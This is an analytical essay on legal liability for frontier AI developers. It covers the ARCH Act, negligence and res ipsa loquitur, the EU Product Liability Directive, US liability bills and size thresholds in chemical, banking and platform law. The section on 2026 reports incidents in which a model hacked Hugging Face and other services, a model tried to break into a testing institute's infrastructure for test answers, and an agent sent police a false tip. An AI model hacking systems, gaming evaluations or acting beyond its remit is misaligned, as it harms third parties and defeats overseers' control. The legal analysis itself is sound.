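The claim about care is doubtful. The manufacturer and the researchers reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent by having the program predict health as well as cost. Henson stresses the 16 per cent that remained, but such a simple fix suggests most of the harm came from a poor design choice, which is a matter for negligence. She accepts that a court might find the harm foreseeable. Her example also weakens the case for making liability depend on scale, because a program like this needs far less than 10^26 FLOP, and any abnormal danger would come from what hospitals use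 it for.

### The ARCH Act

A legislature could settle the question without waiting for a court. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill for states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). The bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

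A frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. (The number is in square brackets, so a state could choose another.) A frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and must have capabilities sufficient to cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

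- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The table compares what an injured person would have to show under this bill and under the common law.

| What the injured person must show | Negligence | Common-law strict liability | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was careless | Yes | No | No |
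| The activity was abnormally dangerous | No | Yes; a judge decides | No; the bill declares it |
| The developer has carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| The harm reached a minimum size | No | No | Yes |
| The model caused the harm | Yes, and the carelessness must have made the difference | Yes | Yes |

Compute determines which companies can be liable, but a victim still has to prove that a model caused the catastrophe. The capability test will rarely matter in a lawsuit, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was evidently capable of causing one.

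The compute test applies to the developer, not the model. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the covered models as ones trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the bill's definition of a frontier model has no such requirement. Suppose one company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and later an unrelated small one with 10^24. A start-up that has never trained anything larger builds an equally capable small model. If each small model causes a catastrophic blackout, only the first company is strictly liable, although its large model had nothing to do with the blackout. In that case, it would be fair to complain that the law penalises developers for being large. Applying the compute test to the harmful model would treat the two companies alike, but the start-up would still escape strict liability if its model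 were the only one to cause a disaster.

The bill's declaration is also broader than the summary. According to the summary, developing frontier AI counts as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. The bill declares the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law" without that condition, and it preserves existing claims. Someone with a smaller injury could therefore cite the declaration and sue under ordinary strict liability.

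Developers that publish their models' weights have more limited liability than others. They are liable only for catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable and that happen within five years of the release. The bill probably limits their liability because nobody can control or withdraw a model once others have copied it. But this lack of control also makes publishing the weights riskier, so it seems strange to hold these developers liable for less.

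The bill exempts cloud providers, ordinary users, accredited universities, and businesses that deploy, resell or build on a frontier model but are independent of its developer. Other laws still apply to them. The bill also cancels contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability under it. The institute justifies this by saying that developers use such contracts to push the risk onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model.

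The institute also argues for strict liability on the grounds that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. These are good reasons to make negligence easier to prove, but not to impose strict liability, because they do not show that the danger would remain if the companies were careful.

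The penalties are the hardest part of the bill to defend. A state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit per violation if the catastrophe involves critical infrastructure. But the strict liability section doesn't require developers to do or avoid anything, so it is unclear what a careful developer would have violated. Compensation without fault is fair if developers owe it to the victims, but adding a penalty for a disaster that no reasonable precaution would have prevented looks much more like punishing them for having built the model.

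### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In one of the article's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Ramakrishnan thinks it highly implausible that the developer should have to repay the victim merely for releasing a model that teaches well. In another example, a developer gives a university a copy of a model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases, but the university does this carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had no reason to expect the university to be careless.

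Legislators could limit strict liability to catastrophes, as the ARCH Act does, which would exclude both the theft and the single misdiagnosis. But if the university's mistake killed 100 patients, the bill would make the developer, but not the university, strictly liable. The patients' families could still sue the university for negligence, but the developer could not protect itself by contract.

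The limit is also lower than it looks, because the bill adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. Suppose tens of millions of people ask a model about their symptoms, and in one year 100 of them die after it suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If their families can prove causation, the deaths count as a catastrophe under the bill, even if the model's advice saved thousands of others.

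That example illustrates Ramakrishnan's main objection, which is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while capturing only part of the benefit. Suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns a developer $1 million a year, is worth another $20 million to the public and causes $5 million of harm. Society gains $16 million, but under strict liability the developer loses $4 million and will probably make the model refuse to answer. Under negligence, it can go on answering as long as doing so is reasonable. (The figures are illustrative.)

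Weil and Shavell would solve this with subsidies for activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about medicine, because the developer could take the money and still have the model refuse. The government would have to subsidise particular abilities, which would take a lot of expertise. An English judge argued more bluntly in 1880 that if a dangerous machine's profits cannot pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. That is true if the owner's profits roughly equal the machine's value to society, but it is a poor argument about vaccines, which Ramakrishnan says liability has probably driven from the market in some cases.

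Ramakrishnan also considers strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but it is hard to decide which capabilities should qualify. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own might, but it is less clear how a court should treat one that finds weaknesses in complicated code, since defenders also need that ability. The ARCH Act largely avoids this problem by basing liability on the size of the harm after it happens. However, a developer that publishes a security tool would still pay for the attacks it enables and receive nothing for those it stops, even though the tool may stop more attacks than it enables.

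### Harms too large to insure or pay for

A general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that insurers may be unable to price them. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. The ARCH Act's thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion are below that limit, so some harms that meet them could be insured, but the disasters that worry Weil most are far larger.

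He proposes charging developers for those disasters before they happen. If a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, the odds that a model kills a million people are one in 10,000, and the odds that it wipes out humanity are one in a million. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second, which come to $81 billion at $10 million per death. Courts would spread that sum over the accidents that victims can sue for.

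Nearly all of the $81 billion depends on the estimate for extinction, which nobody can measure. With Ng's rough figure of one in ten million, the total would fall to $9 billion. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and Weil's proposal would have to relax that rule to reach a careful developer. Charging such a developer for the risk it imposed may be reasonable, but calling the charge punitive would unfairly condemn it for malice or recklessness it did not show. A different name would help, as it would with the EU's "systemic risk" label.

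Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability also works badly when a company could not pay for the disaster. In one of the article's examples, a company with $5 billion in assets chooses among three sets of precautions against a possible $200 billion disaster. The last two columns follow from those figures and include the cost of the precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Company's expected cost if liable | Company's expected cost if not liable |
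|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the company is liable whatever it does, so it chooses the basic precautions at $60 million. Under negligence, if a court would excuse it for taking the advanced precautions, it would choose those instead, at $50 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to take the comprehensive precautions, but on these numbers the incentive is too small. Even if a court required them, the company would save money by taking the basic precautions and accepting the risk of bankruptcy. Yet moving from advanced to comprehensive precautions would cost $150 million and prevent $800 million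 in expected harm. Neither kind of liability gets the company to do this, so the public would need a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

### How the debate moved in 2026

In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into several services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the data reportedly stolen, the answers to a test of hacking ability, as fairly harmless. But OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

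Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, calls this a perfect example of why AI should count as ultrahazardous (an older term for abnormally dangerous). It certainly illustrates a serious risk. But by Porcaro's account, OpenAI tested the model "with few safeguards", which sounds like carelessness. That makes the example more like the tank car with the broken lid in *Indiana Harbor* than like careful blasting, and we can't tell from it how much risk would remain if a company contained its model properly and watched it closely.

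Porcaro mentions another incident that is somewhat better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to break into the institute's testing infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task. If models from different companies keep attempting this, even good containment will probably fail sometimes, and a court would need to know how often.

Porcaro admits that strict liability has traditionally covered activities that threaten physical harm, which would exclude most data theft. Henson accepts the same limit. The Hugging Face breach would probably not meet the ARCH Act's definition of catastrophic harm either.

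The incidents nevertheless changed the politics. A year earlier, much of the argument had been about the burden on developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) was answering Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school who warned that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. By September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley was calling for AI companies to be liable for whatever their bots did. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed with Hawley but complained that some on the libertarian right were using liability as an argument against regulation. Later that month, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

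In October, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) described two more incidents, in which an Anthropic agent had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither the applications nor the tip had any effect, but the White House ordered frontier companies to disclose similar cases. Kahn warned that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

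Anthropic described its research agent as "non-frontier", which is a small piece of evidence against using a model's size to decide whether it can get out of control.

### Whether scale alone could be enough

Training compute is a less direct measure of danger than a quantity of dynamite, because dynamite itself explodes, whereas a developer uses up compute in making a model. That model might be good at hacking, or it might only generate holiday videos. To decide whether a highly significant risk remained, a judge would have to ask what the model could do, who had access to it and how well its safeguards worked. A large training run would be a reason to ask these questions, but the judge could not answer them from the size of the run.

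Scale shows that developing a frontier model is rare and expensive, but rare and expensive activities, such as restoring a cathedral, aren't necessarily dangerous. A plaintiff would do better to show that a developer followed the best safety practice available and its model seriously hurt people anyway.

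## How fault, defect and causation are presumed after harm

Someone injured by a frontier model will usually have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. Most of the evidence will be on the developer's computers, and few outsiders could interpret it. Courts have long dealt with similar problems through rules that let a claimant prove one fact in place of another. If a court ever holds a developer at fault because of the size of its training run, it will probably do so through one of these rules, since the frontier statutes leave compensation to ordinary law.

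### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

In 1920 New York's highest court considered the case of a man who died when a car hit the buggy he was driving after dark without the lights that a statute required. The court held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself, so the jury could not excuse it as reasonable. Lawyers call this rule negligence *per se*.

The Restatement (Third) limits the rule to accidents of the type the statute was designed to prevent, and to victims it was meant to protect. The breach must also have caused the accident. In an English case of 1874, a shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading.

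The three states with frontier AI laws give different weight to a breach of a statute. California's Evidence Code presumes a lack of due care if certain conditions are met, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. In New York, an unexcused breach of a state safety statute is negligence in itself. Illinois courts treat a breach as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can answer by showing that it acted reasonably.

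The three frontier statutes do not let victims sue for a breach, but a victim can already sue for negligence at common law and could cite the breach as evidence. A judge might allow this, or might decide that legislators who left enforcement to officials did not want private plaintiffs to benefit from a breach. The New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January 2027, so courts there have not yet had to decide this.

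Suppose a large developer's published safety framework requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights. The company stops enforcing the rule, a thief copies the weights with one stolen password, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network, killing 60 patients. The company has broken SB 53 by departing from its framework. The deaths are the kind of disaster the framework was supposed to address, and a second approval would probably have prevented the theft. A California court could therefore presume the company was negligent.

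Most breaches would help a victim much less. If the company had published its framework three weeks late, the delay would not have caused the theft. The company could also argue that the transparency rules exist to inform the public, just as the order about pens existed to prevent disease. A man who loses $10,000 to a scam would struggle to rely on a framework about catastrophic risk, because the statute was not designed to prevent losses like his.

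Compute makes some difference here. A rival with the same lax security that had trained its model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have no statutory framework to depart from, so its victims would have to prove carelessness without the presumption. This gives the rival an advantage, but the first company could have avoided the presumption by keeping its own promise. The first company might also be excused if it had reasonably miscalculated its training compute, since the Restatement excuses people who neither knew nor should have known the facts that made a statute apply to them.

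The more serious problem is that a company with a demanding framework makes more promises that it could break. If courts presume negligence from any departure from its framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

### When the accident itself is evidence

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that had fallen from a Liverpool warehouse. He could not say what had gone wrong inside. The judges thought barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so they left it to the warehouse owner to show otherwise. This rule is known as *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

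California's Supreme Court extended this presumption in 1944 to a patient who had his appendix removed and woke up with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious and could not identify who was responsible, the court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. This resembles Duff's idea of answerability, although the patient first had to show an injury that called for an explanation.

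Ramakrishnan compares two versions of the rule. The older one depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury, which isn't much help in identifying careless AI developers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility for an agent may be divided among the company that made the model, a cloud provider, a business that customised it and the user who gave it a task. The newer version depends on whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people like the defendant were negligent.

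That is a question about proportions. Let c be the share of developers who are careless, a the chance that a careless developer's model causes a certain kind of accident, and b the chance that a careful developer's model does. If carelessness is to blame for every accident at a careless developer (a simplification), the share of accidents due to carelessness is

c × a / (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

Suppose one developer in five is careless, and careful developers have one accident per 1,000 models. If careless developers have ten accidents per 1,000 models, they account for about 71 per cent of accidents, and an accident is good evidence of carelessness. If they have only two per 1,000, they account for 33 per cent, and most accidents happen to careful developers.

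Suppose that models above 10^26 FLOP are ten times as likely to cause accidents, whether or not their developers are careful. Both a and b increase tenfold, so the answer doesn't change. A large training run can be evidence that a model is dangerous without being evidence that its developer was careless. If care also works less well on very large models, as it may when nobody knows how to make them reliably safe, a and b move closer together and an accident becomes weaker evidence of fault. A court that applied *res ipsa loquitur* properly would then be less willing to infer negligence from an accident at a frontier developer, and the victims would need another argument.

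### A malfunction rule for AI models

Product liability law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. If a new television catches fire while its owner is watching it, a jury can infer that it was defective without knowing which part failed. Whether the rule covers AI systems depends partly on whether courts treat them as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a boy's suicide, the court held that a chatbot app could be a product and let claims about its design proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

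Product liability still leaves gaps, because a model that escapes during internal testing may never have been sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes bringing the malfunction doctrine into negligence law. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go before a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it had done wrong.

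Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. One covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The other covers behaviour that violates users' or other people's clear safety expectations. It is less clear that a hacking agent has malfunctioned if it attacks a company because its user told it to, even though the attack would be a crime if a person carried it out.

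The proposal is partly a response to the shortage of expert witnesses. Many specialists who test frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Their organisations also depend on the developers for access to models. An injured person might have all the relevant documents and still find nobody qualified and willing to explain them to a jury.

This would help plaintiffs less than it may seem to, because it concerns only the burden of producing evidence. The developer could present its tests and safeguards, and the jury could still find in its favor. If the jury thought the evidence was evenly balanced, the developer would win. Critics could reasonably doubt that jurors who have read a chatbot's messages to a suicidal teenager will weigh the safeguards calmly, but the jurors would be reacting to the messages, which a small model can also send.

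The doctrine would also not help a victim whose kind of loss negligence law does not cover. Suppose a model repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends a large sum investigating. A person who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but tort law generally would not compensate the company. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release agents that behave this way, and that they base the content of that duty on the Act.

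### Reasons not to investigate

Making it easier to sue could also make developers less willing to investigate their own models, a problem Ramakrishnan sees with liability in general.

Another problem arises once a company has caused more harm than it can pay for. For example, if a company with $5 billion in assets expects to lose a $20 billion lawsuit, it has little left to lose from a second accident, and a risky product that might earn $30 billion could save it. Ramakrishnan calls taking such a risk "gambling for resurrection" and worries that it would make a developer in financial trouble race even faster.

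Legislators could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate harms or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could also make directors personally liable if the company had neglected a precaution that a comparable developer was using. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas are worth exploring but doubts they would be enough without a legal duty to investigate before anyone is hurt.

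Even such a duty would not remove the incentive entirely, because a developer that must test its model and hand the results to plaintiffs has a reason to choose easy tests.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further in writing presumptions into legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products, expressly including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes companies liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

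Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 lists situations in which a court must presume the defect, the link or both. It also gives the company the right to rebut each presumption, and the last column gives examples of how the company might do this.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | How the company might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
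| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | Defect | Show that the product was as safe as people could expect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Show that the breach did not make the product unsafe |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect | Show that somebody tampered with the product after its sale |
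| The claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it | Causal link | Show that something else caused the damage |
| Even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood |

The last row matters most for AI. The Directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A lawyer could cite a very large training run as a sign of complexity, but a much smaller neural network can be just as hard to explain. Difficulty alone is also not enough, because the claimant must still show that the defect or causal link is likely.

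Compute could have more influence through the rule about safety requirements. Recall the start-up that trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and suppose it skipped the adversarial testing that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. Criminals use the model to shut down an electricity network, and people on home ventilators die. Their families would argue as follows:

1. The model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act presumed that it had high-impact capabilities and the start-up had to test it.
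2. The start-up did not test it, which breached a mandatory safety requirement, so the court should presume a defect.
3. Deaths from a cyberattack are typical of that defect, so the court should presume that the defect caused them.

A large training run would thus be the first step towards paying damages. The argument could fail at the second step, because Article 55 regulates what providers do, and a court might not treat it as a product safety requirement. It would very probably fail if the harm came from one user following bad medical advice, since Article 55 covers large-scale risks. The start-up could also try to prove that proper testing would have found nothing to fix. Even if the start-up lost, the court would have found the product defective without deciding that anyone was to blame.

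The Directive has limits that favour companies. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business could not claim if an AI agent attacked its servers. A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

The Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach influenced the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault remain mostly a matter for national law.

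### The American liability bills

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to use lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue. The bill has no compute threshold and covers almost any software that makes predictions or decisions. It also covers financial loss and emotional distress, which negligence law often does not.

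A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if it had taken "all possible care". The bill includes the malfunction doctrine, so a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

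Its treatment of safety statutes is harsher. If a product did not comply with an applicable safety statute, the court would have to deem it defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce, with no provision for excuses or rebuttal. Compliance would only be a factor for the court to consider.

This rule could be unfair in combination with the state frontier laws. If SB 53 counted as a product safety statute, a large developer that departed from its framework might have its model deemed defective, even if it had good reasons and the departure did not make the model less safe. The developer could still argue that SB 53 regulates developers rather than products, and the claimant would still have to prove causation. But because compute helps determine which developers must have a framework, this rule comes closest of those discussed here to making liability follow automatically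 from breach of a compute-based duty. A right to rebut the defect would make it fairer.

According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier. Developers would have good reason to object to this, since they cannot go back and change a design.

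In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. This would help people who never bought anything from a developer or agreed to its terms, and who could not have protected themselves by choosing a different product.

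Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have focused on hacking. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm also wanted Congress to make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries linked to AI cyber incidents.

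The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by US senators, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), people who operate agents recklessly would face criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.

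The words "should have known" partly address Ramakrishnan's worry, because a developer could not protect itself by refusing to test. They also mean that a developer could commit a crime through carelessness, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison. That is far harsher than anything in the state frontier laws. But to convict a developer, the state would have to prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

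A prosecutor might use training compute to show what a developer should have known. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP has good reason to suspect that it can hack, though the developer's own test results would be much better evidence. Compute would not show whether the safeguards were reasonable. A developer with an enormous model and good safeguards should therefore be acquitted, while one that released a small hacking agent with no safeguards could be convicted.

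## Duties triggered by size in chemical, banking and platform law

Regulators of chemical plants, banks and online platforms decide who owes certain duties largely by size. These duties apply long before any accident, whereas liability rules mostly apply after one. The EU's chemical rules alone cover about 12,000 industrial sites. If regulating AI developers by the size of their training runs is unfair, these older rules should be unfair too, unless they differ in some relevant way.

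### Chemicals: tonnes on the site

Chemical law sets a site's duties according to how much of a dangerous substance it holds. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, divides sites into a lower and an upper tier. It uses quantity as a proxy for hazard, so the more dangerous the substance, the less of it a site can hold before the duties begin. The tiers begin at 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine, and 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes for one type of ammonium nitrate. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2010) proposed the chlorine figures, and the final directive kept them.

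An operator with several substances has to add them up. If q is the quantity of each substance on the site and Q is its threshold, the site belongs in the tier when

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 10 tonnes of bromine is below the lower-tier thresholds of 10 and 20 tonnes. It is still a lower-tier site, because each quantity is divided by its threshold and the results are added, and 6/10 + 10/20 = 1.1, which is more than 1. The compute statutes have no equivalent rule, so a company that has separately trained ten models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each is not a frontier developer in California, where the threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to each model.

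The American process safety rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992, applies to any single process with at least 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms) of chlorine. A factory with one tonne therefore has duties in the United States but is well below the European threshold. The American rule mainly protects workers near the equipment, who can die in a leak too small to reach the next street, while Seveso III deals with major accidents. Legislators with different aims can reasonably choose different thresholds, so the tenfold gap between the European and Californian compute thresholds does not by itself make compute an arbitrary measure.

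A Seveso operator must tell the authorities what it holds and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan, and the authorities can stop a site from opening if the report reveals serious deficiencies. The European Union also requires operators to prove, whenever an inspector asks, that they have taken all necessary measures. This puts the burden of proof on companies even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing, and it is more demanding than most of what the American frontier AI laws require. But operators have to prove only that their own precautions are adequate, which they are well placed to do, and not that a chemical such as chlorine is harmless.

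The European Commission can propose legislation to exclude a substance from the directive if it finds that it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a major accident under reasonably foreseeable normal and abnormal conditions. It considers the substance's physical form, inherent properties, concentration in mixtures and, where appropriate, usual packaging. A member state can start the process by sending evidence. The preamble gives avoiding unnecessary burdens as a reason for acting quickly.

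An exclusion would cover everyone who holds the substance, so an operator cannot obtain one by showing that its own staff are careful. A similar procedure for AI could exclude a class of models, such as video generators, without anyone having to examine each developer's claims. The test would have to be less strict than the one for chemicals, because it would be very hard to show that a general-purpose model could not possibly contribute to a disaster.

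One American dispute about fairness concerned an exemption from the thresholds. OSHA had long exempted retailers, including farm suppliers that sold mostly to farmers, even if they stored large amounts of ammonia. After a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people, OSHA narrowed the exemption in a memorandum, and the suppliers sued. A federal appeals court sided with them in 2016 because OSHA had changed their obligations without first consulting the public. It did not rule that the thresholds were unfair. Ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded, was not on OSHA's list, so even a rule that measures hazardous substances directly can miss a dangerous one.

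### Banks: assets on the balance sheet

Banking law measures size by assets, mainly the loans and bonds a bank holds. Assets roughly indicate how many depositors, borrowers and other banks would suffer if the bank failed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter standards on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more capital and ready cash, write "living wills" explaining how to wind them up in an orderly way, and undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession.

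The Federal Reserve could adjust the standards for different banks, but a bank could not leave the category by proving that it was well run. Regional banks complained that they were subject to rules designed for Wall Street even though they mostly took deposits and made ordinary loans. They took this complaint to Congress, which in 2018 raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it saw a need.

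Silicon Valley Bank had supported a higher threshold, and its chief executive told the Senate in 2015 that the bank, like others of its size, posed no systemic risk. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. The following March, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day and the bank collapsed. The government guaranteed all its deposits, using a power that Congress had reserved for systemic risks. Stricter standards might not have saved the bank, though the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser approach had weakened supervision. Legislators who raise a compute threshold to spare harmless models similarly risk exempting a dangerous one.

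For insurers and other non-banks, Congress instead had a council of regulators, led by the Treasury Secretary, decide case by case whether a company's financial distress could threaten the stability of the American financial system. Under the council's original guidance, having $50 billion in assets was only the first step towards closer review. In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve, and MetLife sued.

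In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled MetLife's designation. The council's guidance had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the damage that would follow. It also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

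MetLife won because officials had made a finding about one company without doing the work to support it, so the case did not establish that regulating companies by size is unfair. Banks could not challenge their asset threshold in the same way, since no official had to find anything about a particular bank except its size. This is a problem for the view that individual assessment cures unfairness, because such assessment gives a company more to contest but is also slow and hard to defend in court. The council designated only four non-bank companies, and by the end of 2018 none was still designated. One of them, GE Capital, got out of its designation by shedding more than half its assets.

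### Platforms: users in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content, classifies a platform as a "very large online platform" when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Act uses the number of users as a measure of reach because a dangerous toy or a false health claim can do more damage on a platform that more people use.

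The provider must then assess the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. It must pay for an independent audit, publish an archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to data, and offer users recommendations that are not based on profiling. It cannot avoid these duties by showing that its platform is safe, but the Commission ends the designation if the platform stays below 45 million users for a year. The adult site Stripchat lost its designation this way in 2025.

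Amazon challenged the rule after the Commission designated its store in April 2023. The company accepted that it had more than 45 million users but argued that the threshold infringed several of its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court of the European Union dismissed all its claims in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025).

Amazon mainly argued that a marketplace can be very large without posing a systemic risk. It said that banks form a system because the failure of one can bring down others, whereas trouble at one online shop does not spread to the next. The judges replied that "systemic" in this law refers to risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that a marketplace can create such risks even if its problems do not spread to other marketplaces.

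Amazon also argued that its customers mostly write about products rather than politics, and that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces, which have less of a reputation to protect. The judges pointed out that Amazon's advertising rules prohibited political and discriminatory content, which suggested that people might try to post it. Amazon had also conceded that sellers could offer illegal goods on a marketplace of any size. Even if its checks had worked so far, many people might see illegal content in future.

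A developer with a good safety record would probably get a similar answer. That answer seems fair for monitoring duties, since a good record comes partly from monitoring. It is less convincing as a reason to require expensive precautions that don't address any risk the developer poses.

Amazon then argued that a less restrictive law was possible. Officials could have looked at the nature of each platform, or legislators could have used a presumption that companies can contest, as in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The judges thought this would take longer and use up money the Commission needed for enforcement. Amazon had not produced an estimate of what changing its computer systems would cost, and the judges held that consumer protection can justify even significant costs.

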